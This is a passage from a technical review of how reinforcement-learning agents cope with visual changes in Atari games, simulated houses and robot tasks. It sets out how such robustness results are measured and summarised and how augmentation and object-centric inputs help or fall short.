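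Losing a colour matters less if the game provides the same information in another way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on Ms. Pac-Man with several kinds of simplified image. Agents scored 5,880 when the images removed the background but kept each object's grey-level appearance, and 4,833 when plain white boxes replaced the objects. The boxes hide shape as well as brightness, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of colour alone. The agents that saw only boxes still did better than ordinary pixel-based agents, which scored 3,174.

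In Skiing, white boxes also hide which way the skier is facing, but agents trained on them scored within 2% of the pixel-based agents. Blüml and colleagues suggest that agents can infer such details from movement across four successive frames. But all these agents learned with the simplified images from the start. An agent that had learned to depend on a ghost's colour might not have learned another cue to use when the colour changed.

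How the agent trained can also affect whether a colour carries information. In the simulated houses, for example, the painted walls may have served as landmarks.

### Changes that bring other changes with them

Replacing an object's model can change its size as well as its look. The new fridge was the largest such case in the houses of Srivastava and colleagues, but two of the new beds also changed the length of the shortest path to the goal, by up to 0.25 metres. Replacing the television did not change the path, which makes it the cleanest test of the goal's appearance. Replacing the other objects changed the path by at most 0.07 metres, and new surfaces, lighting, sky and clutter did not change it.

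These differences are small for this task. Even the new fridge adds or removes only about two forward steps in an episode of up to 200. The same relative change could matter much more in a game that requires precise timing. A useful control for the oversized fireball in Kangaroo would be the coconut's picture enlarged to the fireball's size. If the agent fails as often with the enlarged coconut as with the fireball, the size is probably responsible.

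In Seaquest, JAXtari's "mines" modification combines two changes in a way that is harder to notice. It replaces the pictures of sharks and enemy submarines with mines, which makes the enemies look unfamiliar and also makes the two kinds look the same. An agent that treated sharks and submarines differently could fail for either reason. Giving each a different new picture would test the effect of unfamiliar pictures while keeping the two kinds of enemy visibly distinct.

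### When training does not determine the right answer

An agent's response to a change can be neither right nor wrong. The maze agent that had trained on a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of trials. Its success rate is 89% if the goal is "yellow" and 11% if the goal is "line", so the score depends on which goal the tester chose afterwards, and only the preference for the yellow gem is a finding about the agent.

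Atari modifications can create the same ambiguity in a less obvious way. One JAXtari modification of Kangaroo draws the baby as a monkey. In training, the monkey picture marked an enemy and that place in the level marked a rescue, so the two cues now conflict. An agent that fails to complete the rescue loses points, but it may have recognised the picture correctly.

The ambiguity is weaker when no other object could plausibly be the goal. If a house has a new bed, the agent gains nothing by avoiding it, and no other object looks more like the old bed. A failure still doesn't show what the agent was looking for, but we can call it a failure without having to choose between two possible goals.

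### Checks in the simulator

Srivastava and colleagues accepted an altered house only if it passed three checks:

- The agent can reach the same floor positions as in the training house.
- Every starting position used in the test is still reachable.
- The house contains the same number of goal objects.

The first two checks detect new obstacles and openings. The third matters because an extra object, such as a second bed, could make the task easier. The researchers ran the checks on three separate loads of the simulator, in case it did not build the house identically every time. They used only one load for the set of houses that tested the goal's appearance in combination with other changes.

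The checks are strong evidence that the floor plan stayed the same, at least at the resolution of the 25-centimetre grid, but they do not cover everything that affects success. The house with the new fridge passed all three, and only a separate measurement revealed the change in path length. An episode also counts as a success only if the goal is in view, and the checks do not compare the positions from which it is visible. If a bed behind a table were replaced with a lower one, the house could pass all three checks even though the bed had become harder to see. A further check could list every position and camera angle that would count as a success in each house and compare the lists.

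No check on geometry can show whether the agent used a wall's colour as a landmark. That requires an experiment with the agent itself.

### Human play and retraining

Even if people can still play a changed game, an object that they see clearly may be invisible to the agent. Having people play from the agent's own images would be a better test. Human scores can also fall for reasons other than difficulty, as they may have in Ms. Pac-Man's new maze. Delfosse and colleagues add that their variations have no standard scale of difficulty, which makes it hard to judge how significant a given drop in an agent's score is.

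Researchers can avoid the difference in vision by training a new agent on the changed version, with the same inputs and network. Delfosse and colleagues did this with PPO on nine HackAtari variants, using three training seeds. The table gives average scores.

| Game and change | Original agent, original game | Original agent, changed game | Retrained agent, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
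| Freeway: all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Boxing: player has only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Space Invaders: shields removed | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: barrels removed | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

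Black cars are the only change to colour alone. The original agent lost 6.8 points, but a retrained agent scored 32.7, so J* for the changed game is at least that high, allowing for random variation in the averages. Black cars must therefore be visible enough in the grey images, and the whole loss belongs in the second bracket.

Human scores could not settle whether the new Ms. Pac-Man maze was harder than the original, but retraining helps answer the question. The original agent's score fell by 1,856 points in the new maze, while an agent retrained in the new maze scored only 84 points less than the original agent had in the old one. The new maze was evidently about as easy to learn, so greater difficulty explains little of the drop.

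Kangaroo and Donkey Kong show the limit of this control. The retrained agents scored 0, but the changed games are clearly playable, since the few people who tried them averaged 12,200 and 50,000, well above their scores on the original games. An agent that learns by trial and error has to come across a reward before it can learn to seek it, and removing the enemies also removed the easiest points. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemies from Kangaroo but started the player on a random floor, sometimes close to the baby, agents learned to reach it. Retraining can therefore show that a changed game is learnable, but a failure may only mean that the agent did not explore enough.

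With retraining, an agent can learn to play with swapped ghost colours, a larger fireball or a reward for red lines, if the researcher provides that reward. Its success does not show that the original agent should have known what to do without further training. The retrained agent may also have found a new shortcut, so a high score does not show that it plays the changed game as the designer intended.

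### Labelling each change

Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting different kinds of modification separately, because not every modification meaningfully tests generalisation. They say they have assigned every existing JAXtari modification a category and an expected effect.

Such labels prevent some obvious mistakes, like averaging results for a new car colour with results for a penalty for punching. But a label records what the designer intended, and only a test can show whether the modification does that and nothing else. The category "visual shift" is also very broad. Black cars in Freeway, fog in Beamrider and swapped cubes in Q\*bert all fit the formal definition because they leave the rules and rewards unchanged. The black cars keep the relevant information in view, the fog hides some of it, and the swapped cubes reverse a code that the agent had good reason to learn. A more useful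 label would record which of these a change does, how it alters the agent's preprocessed images, and what score an agent achieves after retraining on it.

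## How can scores and averages mislead?

Even a well-controlled visual change can produce a misleading score. The score depends on which measure, baseline and point in training researchers choose, how many training runs they use, and which tests they average. In KAGE-Bench, some of these choices determine which kind of change looks most harmful.

### Distance, success and return

With a filter over the image, KAGE-Bench agents travelled 11.7% less distance, but their success rate fell by 86.8%. A success rate can exaggerate a small change in performance. If success required 490 units and every run fell from 495 to 485, distance would drop by only 2% but success by 100%. Distance can hide failures, because it hardly changes when an agent stops just short of the end.

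Return depends mostly on how often the agent jumps and stalls. By default, the game adds 0.2 points for each unit of new ground and subtracts 10 points for each step with a jump, 5 for each step without horizontal movement and 0.1 for every step. An ideal run gains about 100 points for ground and loses only 50 for time. New backgrounds reduce return the most, by an average of about 820 points, compared with 500 for lighting effects and 450 for filters, but they are only the fourth most harmful of the six groups when measured by success.

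Cherepanov and colleagues also report scores for two control policies that ignore the screen:

| Policy | Success | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.00 | −3,892 |
| Always run right and jump | 0.59 | −5,000 |
| Agents from the filter tests, no filter | 0.83 | −205 |
| The same agents, with filters | 0.11 | −652 |

A policy that always runs and jumps earns a lower return than one that acts at random. But its success rate is higher than the trained agents' average in 25 of the 34 altered settings, though sometimes by less than the margin of error. Neither measure alone shows how well an agent plays, and Cherepanov and colleagues recommend reading them together.

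A small gap in return between training and test may only mean that the agent failed in both, as Kirk and colleagues warn a random policy would. Expressing the gap as a percentage of the training score works for success rates but not for return, which can be negative or close to zero. When a filter removed all colour, average return fell from −9 to −603, which would count as a loss of more than 6,000%.

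### Correcting for random play

A change to a game can make points easier or harder to get by accident. Delfosse and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of random play in their HackAtari study, measuring it separately in each version of a game. Their measure of performance change is

PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|,

where S is the agent's score, R is the score of random play, and the subscripts stand for the modified and original games. JAXtari uses the same formula. A value of 0 means no change, and −100% means that the agent is no better than random play in the modified game.

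Suppose an agent scores 1,000 in the original game and 600 in the modified one, while random play scores 200 and 400. The raw loss is 40%. But the agent's lead over random play shrinks from 800 points to 200, so the loss corrected for random play is 75%.

Subtracting random play's score from the agent's matters in Asterix, where random play scored far more in the variant than in the original. PPO's raw loss there was 35%, and its corrected loss was 58%. In a purely visual shift, the two random scores should be equal apart from chance, because a random policy ignores the image, but the subtraction still affects the percentage. In River Raid, where new colours left PPO below random play, the correction raises its loss from 98% to 108%.

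Subtracting the random-play score does not correct for a change in the value of points. If a variant doubled every reward, an agent that played exactly as before could go from 1,000 to 2,000 while random play went from 200 to 400. The performance change would be +100%. Something like this may have happened in Asterix, where IMPALA's performance change is about +7,000%. The formula is also unstable when an agent barely beat random play in the original game. If random play scores 200 in both versions and the agent falls from 210 to 190, the performance change is −200%.

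A second reference score helps with both problems. If T_mod is the score of an agent retrained on the modified game, the ratio

(S_mod − R_mod) / (T_mod − R_mod)

shows how much of the achievable lead over random play the original agent kept. Doubling every reward leaves this ratio unchanged. It also has a weakness, since it means little if the retrained agent fails to learn, as happened in Kangaroo without monkeys.

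### Which point in training?

An agent's score under a visual shift can rise and fall during training even while its training score improves. Cherepanov and colleagues tested each agent every 300 updates, which their settings imply was about five times per run, with 128 episodes in each setting. They then took the highest value of each measure in each setting. The following invented run shows the effect of this rule:

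| Success | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training colours | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| New colours | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The best values, 1.00 and 0.50, give a loss of 50%, but they come from different stages of training. That loss therefore does not describe any single policy, whereas the theorem about visual shifts concerns one fixed policy. The agent at the second test lost 41%, and the final agent, which scored 1.00 and 0.10, lost 90%.

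Cherepanov and colleagues chose this rule to find out whether a method could ever handle a given shift. The best value is the most the run achieved at any tested point, so it does not depend on an arbitrary choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the agent). This is a good argument for the rule when agents fail. Agents facing rotated hues averaged 0.01 even at their best, so an unlucky choice of checkpoint cannot explain the result.

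The rule is less suitable for moderate losses or for comparing methods. It selects checkpoints by their test scores, which nobody would have when deploying an agent in unseen conditions. Choosing the best score also inflates the result by chance. If an agent's true success rate under the new colours were 0.50 at all five tests, the best of the five scores would average about 0.55. The inflation is greater for methods whose scores fluctuate more or that researchers test more often.

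Differences in scoring rules have changed the apparent ranking of algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), re-examined results on 26 Atari games. The published results for the algorithm CURL used a best-score rule, and CURL had seemed better than an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to DER, it scored far higher than CURL's published results.

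The simplest remedy is to report the final agent's score, as Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) do in *CRAX*, a set of tests for safe reinforcement learning. A single final checkpoint can be noisy, so researchers can instead average the scores of the last few. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does this, and reports that the scores of two versions of DQN typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints. Researchers who want the best checkpoint can choose it using a third set of colours and keep the test colours for the final measurement.

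### How many training runs?

Suppose that one training run in five produces an agent with some unusual behaviour, such as ignoring the colour of its goal. A study with three runs will miss it with probability

0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

If a behaviour appears in 20% of training runs, ten runs will miss it 11% of the time, and it takes 14 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Rarer behaviours need far more runs, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found some only by training 512 agents. Not seeing a behaviour in a few runs is therefore weak evidence that it is rare. If it appears in none of three runs, its true rate could still be as high as 56%, using the 95% Wilson interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference* reports that the limit falls to 7.1% when it appears in none of 50.

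Training runs in KAGE-Bench seem to either succeed or fail almost completely. Many of the training scores are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 or 0.60, with standard errors of 0.10, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.16. Those errors would result if nine, eight, seven or six of the ten runs learned the game perfectly and the rest never finished it. An average success of 0.80 may therefore describe no individual agent. Failed runs don't change the percentage loss of success much, because they add almost nothing to the training or the test average. But they reduce the absolute gap. If eight agents fall from 1 to 0.5 and two score 0 throughout, the average falls by 0.4, although every agent that had learned the game lost 0.5.

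Large differences between runs also make comparisons expensive. To detect a true difference Δ between two groups of agents, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning as a later stage of model training, applies this calculation with a standard deviation of 0.05. A difference of 5 percentage points needs 16 runs per group, and a difference of 2 points needs 99. If eight KAGE-Bench runs in ten succeed and two fail, the standard deviation is about 0.42. Detecting a difference of 20 points would then take roughly 70 runs per group, not ten.

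Comparing the same agents before and after a change takes fewer runs than comparing separate groups of agents, because taking the difference between each agent's two scores removes much of the variation between agents. For KAGE-Bench, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten new agents for each of the nine filters, apparently all in the same unfiltered setting. Testing all 90 agents with every filter would have given nine times as many before-and-after comparisons per filter without further training.

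More test episodes cannot replace more training runs. Thirty episodes with one agent give a good estimate of that agent's score but do not show what another training run would produce. The HackAtari study is unclear about whether each agent was trained three times. Its main text describes three "evaluation seeds" per agent, while the caption of its main results refers to three trained agents. Delfosse and colleagues trained their PPO agents with three seeds, but for the agents they took from public collections, the intervals may reflect only variation between episodes.

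### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues proposed ways to summarise a small number of runs. At the time, most papers on Atari reported a mean or median score across games without a measure of uncertainty. A single game with a huge score can dominate the mean, and the median would not change even if nearly half the games scored zero. The researchers ran five algorithms 100 times each and found that the median was still quite uncertain after 50 runs.

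They recommended the interquartile mean instead. It pools the normalised scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the eight scores 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 12, the ordinary mean is 1.9 and the interquartile mean is 0.55. Delfosse and colleagues use it in both the HackAtari study and JAXtari.

The interquartile mean can mislead in tests of robustness because it leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the runs, and the unusual runs may be the main finding. If eight of ten agents score 1.00 with a new colour and two score 0, the interquartile mean is 1.00. Agarwal and colleagues recommend also plotting a performance profile, which gives the share of runs that score above each threshold. In this example, it would show that 20% of the agents had failed.

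The stratified bootstrap estimates how much a summary might change if researchers repeated the whole experiment:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as the study had, at random and with replacement, from that game's own runs.
2. Compute the interquartile mean of the resulting set of scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The stratified bootstrap resamples scores separately for each game, so every game keeps its share of the total. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it can only reuse scores that the study observed. If three runs all score 1.00, every new sample also scores 1.00 and the interval has no width. An agent that fails one run in five will still produce three perfect runs about half the time. Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against 200 runs of one algorithm and found that intervals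 from three runs were too narrow.

An alternative is Student's t interval, which assumes that scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. It extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap by default and the t interval where its assumptions hold. All-or-nothing results would not meet those assumptions. Tomilin and colleagues found that their own intervals shrank rapidly up to five runs and slowly after that, and they settled on ten.

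Even imperfect intervals can help distinguish real losses from chance. When all the bricks in Breakout turned red, IMPALA's score fell 18%, from 303 to 247, but the 95% intervals are 245 to 350 and 175 to 322, so the difference could easily be chance. A red ball and paddle lowered the score to 76, with an interval of 59 to 121, which is a clear loss. Where intervals overlap, Agarwal and colleagues advise computing an interval for the difference, since overlap alone does not show that two scores are the same.

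### Which tests go into the average?

The average loss for a group of tests depends on which tests researchers include. In five of KAGE-Bench's ten background pairs, agents train on a black background and lose 96% of their success on average. In the other five, they lose 7%. None of the ten results is close to the published average of 53.3%. If only two of the ten pairs used black for training, the average would be about 25%, and with eight it would be about 79%. Backgrounds could therefore rank anywhere from slightly below distractors to nearly level with lighting effects, even if the agents behaved the same.

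A single pair can change the ranking. Without the test that adds seven copies of the character, the average loss for distractors would fall from 30.9% to about 19%, and distractors would look less harmful than changes to the character (21.1%).

The layout group contains only one pair, so its loss of 62.8% measures the effect of turning cyan platforms red, not the effect of layout colours in general. The summary table gives the success rate after this change as 0.32 ± 0.00. The errors in that table seem to measure variation between pairs, so a single pair has an error of zero however uncertain its result is. The detailed table, which shows variation between training runs, gives 0.32 ± 0.08.

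KAGE-Bench's pairs come from a pilot study with PPO, and its comparison of augmentation methods used eight of the hardest pairs for PPO. This favours any method that differs from PPO. Plain PPO scored at most 0.06 after the change in seven of these pairs, so a new method could hardly do worse. Augmentation with coloured rectangles helped in those seven pairs but not in the eighth, the recoloured ground, where PPO had kept much of its success. Augmentation may still be a real improvement, but a fair comparison would also include pairs that PPO handles well.

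This selection distorts averages and rankings but not the individual failures, as with the variants in the human study of Atari games. To limit this distortion, researchers can choose tests in advance or draw settings at random from a stated range. If they need a pilot study to find interesting tests, they can train new agents for the final measurement.

Large sets of tests also produce false alarms. If researchers tested 34 changes that had no effect, each at the usual 5% significance level, they would still expect one or two to appear significant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends adjusting for the number of comparisons. The simplest adjustment lowers the threshold for each of the 34 results from 5% to about 0.15%. The near-total failures in KAGE-Bench are too large for the adjustment to matter, but it would affect claims about small losses in performance.

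### What a sound report states

Readers can check for most of these problems if a paper states the choices in the table below. The papers on the three main sets of tests from 2025 and 2026 vary in how fully they state these choices.

| What to state | KAGE-Bench (2026) | HackAtari study (2025) | JAXtari (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Distance, success and return | Game score | Game score |
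| Control policy | Random play and a fixed rule | Random play in both versions | Random play in both versions |
| Point in training | Best value of each measure | After 200 million frames | After 40 million frames |
| Training runs per test | 10 | 3 for PPO, unclear for other agents | 3 |
| Uncertainty | Standard error | 95% bootstrap interval | 95% bootstrap interval |
| Choice of tests | After a pilot with PPO | For the human study, after seeing agents fail | Ready-made variants of 15 games |
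| Result of each test | Table | Table | Plots only |

Of the three studies, KAGE-Bench describes its measures most openly and has the most training runs, but its best-value rule makes its scores hard to compare with those of other studies. The other two studies correct for random play and use better summaries, but three runs are too few for the intervals they report. JAXtari's plots also make it difficult to recompute an average with different tests. Brown and Young's maze study, also from 2026, trained only one agent for each set-up.

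Computing time is no longer a strong reason to stop at three runs. JAXtari's pixel-based agents complete 100 million training steps in an average of 32 minutes on one GPU, and its robustness tests use a tenth as many steps. Even with runs of 100 million steps, ten runs for each of the 15 games would take about 80 GPU-hours.

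## Can training or pretraining make agents robust to these changes?

Some remedies protect agents very well against particular changes in appearance. An agent can train on images with varied colours, receive a map of objects instead of the raw image, or start from a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. None of these protects against every change, and a remedy that works for colour can give no protection against a new camera angle.

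### Varying the images during training

Four augmentation methods from 2020 and 2021 differ mainly in where they use the altered images. In control tasks, all four learn a value function Q(o, a), which estimates the return after the agent sees image o and takes action a.

RAD, from 2020, is the simplest. It alters the training images, for example by cropping them at random, and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged.

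DrQ, from the same year, shifts each image by a few pixels and averages over several shifted copies. Training moves Q(o, a) towards a target y, which is the reward r plus the discounted value of what comes next:

y = r + γ · (1/K) Σ Q(fₖ(o′), a′), with the sum running over k = 1 to K.

Here o′ is the next image, a′ is the next action, γ is the discount factor and f₁ to f_K are random shifts. Averaging makes the target depend less on any one shift.

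Cropping and shifting don't change an image's colours, so they give an agent no reason to ignore colour. Random convolution and random overlay are stronger alterations that do. A random convolution passes the image through a small filter with random weights, which changes the colours but mostly preserves the outlines. A random overlay blends the image with an unrelated photograph. Both can make learning unstable, because the network's training targets depend on its own predictions. If an overlay makes the network overestimate the value of the next image by 10 points, the target is 9.9 points too high when γ is 0.99, and the error spreads to earlier states.

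SODA and SVEA, both from 2021, keep the strong alterations out of the target. SODA trains the policy on ordinary images. Separately, it trains the encoder φ to produce similar activations for an image and its altered copy, by reducing

‖h(φ(τ(o))) − φ̄(o)‖²,

where τ is the strong alteration, h is a small extra network and φ̄ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. SVEA computes y from the unaltered next image and then fits both versions of the current image to it:

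½ (Q(o, a) − y)² + ½ (Q(τ(o), a) − y)².

The network therefore learns to give a scene and its recoloured copy the same value.

On the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, SODA and SVEA scored well above RAD and DrQ when the colours were random. Later results on simulated robot arms show a similar difference between SVEA and DrQ. Wibowo and colleagues estimate that a new background reduced SVEA's return by 40% and DrQ's by 88%. But when the lights also moved, the arm changed colour and a video played in the background, SVEA's return fell by 82%, almost as much as DrQ's.

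### Training for the test

Hansen and Wang introduced SODA together with the benchmark. SODA uses random convolutions to train the agent on randomly coloured scenes, and the benchmark then tests it on the same kind of change with new colours. If training draws hues from the whole colour circle, no test hue can lie outside the training range. A good score on such a test shows that the agent learned to ignore a kind of variation it had trained on, but not that it would have recognised a recoloured object without that training.

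If a robot will work in rooms with walls of many colours, it makes sense for an engineer to train it on walls of many colours. But it is a problem when researchers present the robot's score on those walls as evidence of robustness to visual change in general.

To support the broader claim, researchers have to test agents on changes left out of training. They could train on hues from red to blue and test on purple to see whether the agent extrapolates beyond the colours it has seen. A harder test would leave out a whole factor, for example by randomising colours in training and changing only textures, lighting or shapes in the test. Results from such tests are mixed. In the simulated houses, colour jitter helped PPO under a tinted sky but not with new wall materials. Random textures protected Dai and colleagues' Jaco arms against distractors in the main test, but not against dim light.

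Learning to ignore colour also has a price when colour matters, as it does with the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man.

### A remedy for colour may not help with the camera

RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark, tested several methods on several kinds of change, including colour, moving backgrounds, lighting and camera position. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed its results in 2026. The table gives their success rates (%) for Adroit, a set of manipulation tasks with a simulated hand.

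| Method | Training conditions | New colours, easy | New colours, hard | New camera view, easy | New camera view, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 65 | 60 | 71 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 62 | 32 | 73 | 51 |
| SRM | 67 | 59 | 37 | 61 | 13 |
| SVEA | 51 | 42 | 23 | 42 | 9.9 |
| CURL | 86 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 61 | 23 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 22 |

PIE-G combines a frozen encoder trained on photographs with strong augmentation. It kept 70% of its success under the hard colour changes, more than any other method, but only 19% under the hard camera changes. SGQN, which trains the agent to rely on the pixels a saliency map marks as important, did much better than PIE-G under the camera changes but much worse under the colour changes.

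CURL and VRL3 failed completely under new colours but outscored PIE-G under the hard camera changes. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between the two hard conditions is −0.26. Six methods are too few to show that the rankings truly reverse, but doing well with new colours did not predict doing well with a new camera view.

A likely reason is that recolouring an image, or laying a photograph over it, leaves every object in the same place, whereas a new camera position changes where objects appear, how large they look and which ones overlap. DrQ's small shifts are far milder than a change of camera position. Wibowo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

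The Adroit results also suggest that pretraining alone does not ensure robustness. Like PIE-G, VRL3 starts with an encoder trained on photographs, but this gave it no visible protection against new colours. VRL3 keeps adjusting the encoder as it learns the task, while PIE-G freezes it. Freezing the encoder may have preserved PIE-G's robustness, but PIE-G also used stronger augmentation, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

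The percentage losses are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training scores off published learning curves. The amount of change that counts as "hard" also differs between colour and camera, so comparing two methods in one column is safer than comparing two columns for one method.

A low percentage loss can also come from an agent that scored poorly before the change. In RL-ViGen's driving tasks, DrQ lost 58% of its return on new road layouts, while every other method lost more than 80%. But DrQ had earned only 38 points on the training roads, compared with about 90 for SVEA, SRM and PIE-G. Its 16 points on the new roads were still the highest score, just ahead of SRM's 13. SVEA improved slightly under mild changes of weather and light, from 90 to 98, but fell to 22 under severe ones and to 3 on the new roads.

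The problem is not solved even for changes in appearance alone. On a simulated walking robot with new object colours and lights, no tested method kept more than 53% of its return under the easy changes. In KAGE-Bench, DrQ and SVEA never learned the game.

### Giving the agent objects instead of pixels

An object-centric agent does not have to learn to ignore colour if its input contains no colour information. Suppose a detector D turns each image into a description of the objects in it, and the policy receives only this description. If recolouring an image does not change D's description, the policy receives the same input and assigns the same probability to each action. By the theorem of Cherepanov and colleagues, the generalisation gap is then exactly zero.

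Blüml and colleagues compared several such descriptions in Atari games:

- Object masks keep the grey-level pixels of each object and black out the background.
- Binary masks replace each object with a white box.
- Planes give the network a separate black-and-white image for each class of object, such as one for cars and one for the chicken.
- Semantic vectors list the objects' properties, such as their positions, as numbers.

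They trained PPO agents on each description and on ordinary greyscale images, with three seeds, then tested them on altered games without further training. The table gives scores before and after each change. The changes in the first five rows affect only how the game looks.

| Game and change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes | Semantic vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: both fighters recoloured | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 98.5 | 100 → 100 |
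| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 | 33 → 33 | 30 → 30 |
| River Raid: new game colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
| Amidar: enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |
| Freeway: cars stopped at the edge | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |
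| Ms. Pac-Man: second maze | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 | 7,188 → 264 | 1,697 → 73 |
| River Raid: straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → 12 | 21 → −21 |

Recolouring barely affected agents that used binary masks or planes. Object masks, which still show each object's brightness, helped less. In Freeway they did not help at all, so removing the background was not enough there. In River Raid, agents with object masks lost only 3%, while pixel-based agents lost 95%. The pixel-based agents must have failed there largely because of changes to the colours of the river and its banks, which the masks remove, and not those of the aircraft and ships.

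Redrawing the enemies in Amidar as pigs cut the score of the object-centric agent with planes from 526 to 108, while the scores of pixel-based agents barely changed. Blüml and colleagues do not explain this. The detector may put pigs in a different class from the usual enemies, so that they appear in a plane that was empty during training. That would also explain why agents with binary masks were unaffected, since those masks show every object as a white box in a single image.

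### Why objects do not fix everything

Object-centric agents failed on most changes to the rules or the layout. The mechanism gives reason to expect this, because a stationary car or a new maze changes the description of the scene as well as its appearance. In Freeway with stopped cars, agents using two of the four masked or plane-based object-centric descriptions scored 0, and agents using planes did no better than those using pixels.

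The straight river was harder for the agents with masks than for the pixel-based ones, because the masks hide the river. Blüml and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned the river's course by playing. When the course changed, they could not see the new banks. A description that leaves out irrelevant colour can also leave out relevant scenery, so someone has to decide beforehand what is relevant.

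The Pong results are more surprising. Masks and planes reduced the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle, but the agent with a semantic vector still learned it, even though its input listed the ball and both paddles separately. That agent lost every point when the opponent became lazy, and lost almost as heavily when the opponent was hidden. An object list removes shortcuts based on colour but not those based on position.

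Blüml and colleagues attribute the masks' advantage to the convolutional network, which favours relations between things that are close together in the image. The ball is close to the agent's own paddle when it bounces off it, while the opponent's paddle is on the far side of the screen. This explanation is plausible, but the results vary widely between runs. For planes, the 95% interval under the lazy opponent is −1 to 20.

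*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* presents a more direct remedy, agents called SCoBots that make decisions in stages a person can inspect. A detector lists the objects and their properties, fixed formulas compute relations such as distance and speed, and a small network learns to choose actions from these. A decision tree then replaces the network. A person can delete any property or relation before training. In Pong, deleting the vertical distance between the two paddles stopped agents from relying on the opponent.

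SCoBots can use colour by default, because their list of properties includes each object's most common colour. The designer has to delete this property where it is irrelevant, as in Pong, and keep it where it matters, as with the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. This allows a precise remedy, but only for shortcuts that somebody has already thought of.

SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance in nine of the 15 HackAtari variants that people also played. Delfosse and colleagues found that object-centric agents in general were hardly affected by colour changes but still did badly on most gameplay changes. They conclude that information about objects helps but is not enough.

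*Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the masking study, concentrates on planes, now called object channels. It also tests agents that receive both the channels and the raw pixels. These agents were more robust and needed less training than agents given only pixels. Keeping the pixels restores scenery such as the river, but it also lets the agent use misleading colours again.

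### The detector has to survive the change too

In these Atari experiments, OCAtari supplied the object descriptions, and it can locate objects by reading the console's memory. Repainting a car does not change the position stored in memory, so OCAtari can still locate it. The experiments therefore show how a policy behaves when detection is nearly perfect, which is not guaranteed in a camera-based system.

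Giving an agent object masks can move the failure from the policy to the object detector. *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson, 2020) describes a DQN agent that receives masks computed from the colours and locations of pixels. If an object changes colour, a detector that looks for the old colour may miss it, and the policy then receives a scene without that object.

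Small detection errors can compound when an agent uses several frames at once. Suppose a detector finds the ball in 99% of frames in the original colours and in 90% after a recolouring, and that errors in different frames are independent. An agent that looks at four frames sees the ball in all of them 96% of the time originally (0.99⁴) but only 66% of the time after the recolouring (0.90⁴). The effect on the agent's performance depends on whether its policy has learned to cope with a missing ball, and a policy trained with a perfect detector will rarely have encountered one.

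Newer agents detect objects from the image. *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2026) represents a scene as a set of object tokens, one short list of numbers per object, and the set can grow or shrink as objects come and go. Changing the appearance of a scene tests such an agent's detector and policy together, which is closer to what a robot would face.

*Mask World Model* needs only camera images at test time, with no separate detector. During training, the network learns to predict future object masks instead of future images, so it gains nothing by modelling reflections or textures. On a real robot, it succeeded in 67.5% of attempts across four tasks in ordinary conditions. As mentioned earlier, it did much worse with recoloured objects and worse still with a new tablecloth. The network doesn't have to reproduce colours to predict masks, but this training doesn't force it to recognise an object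 in a colour it has never seen.

### Pretraining in robot policies

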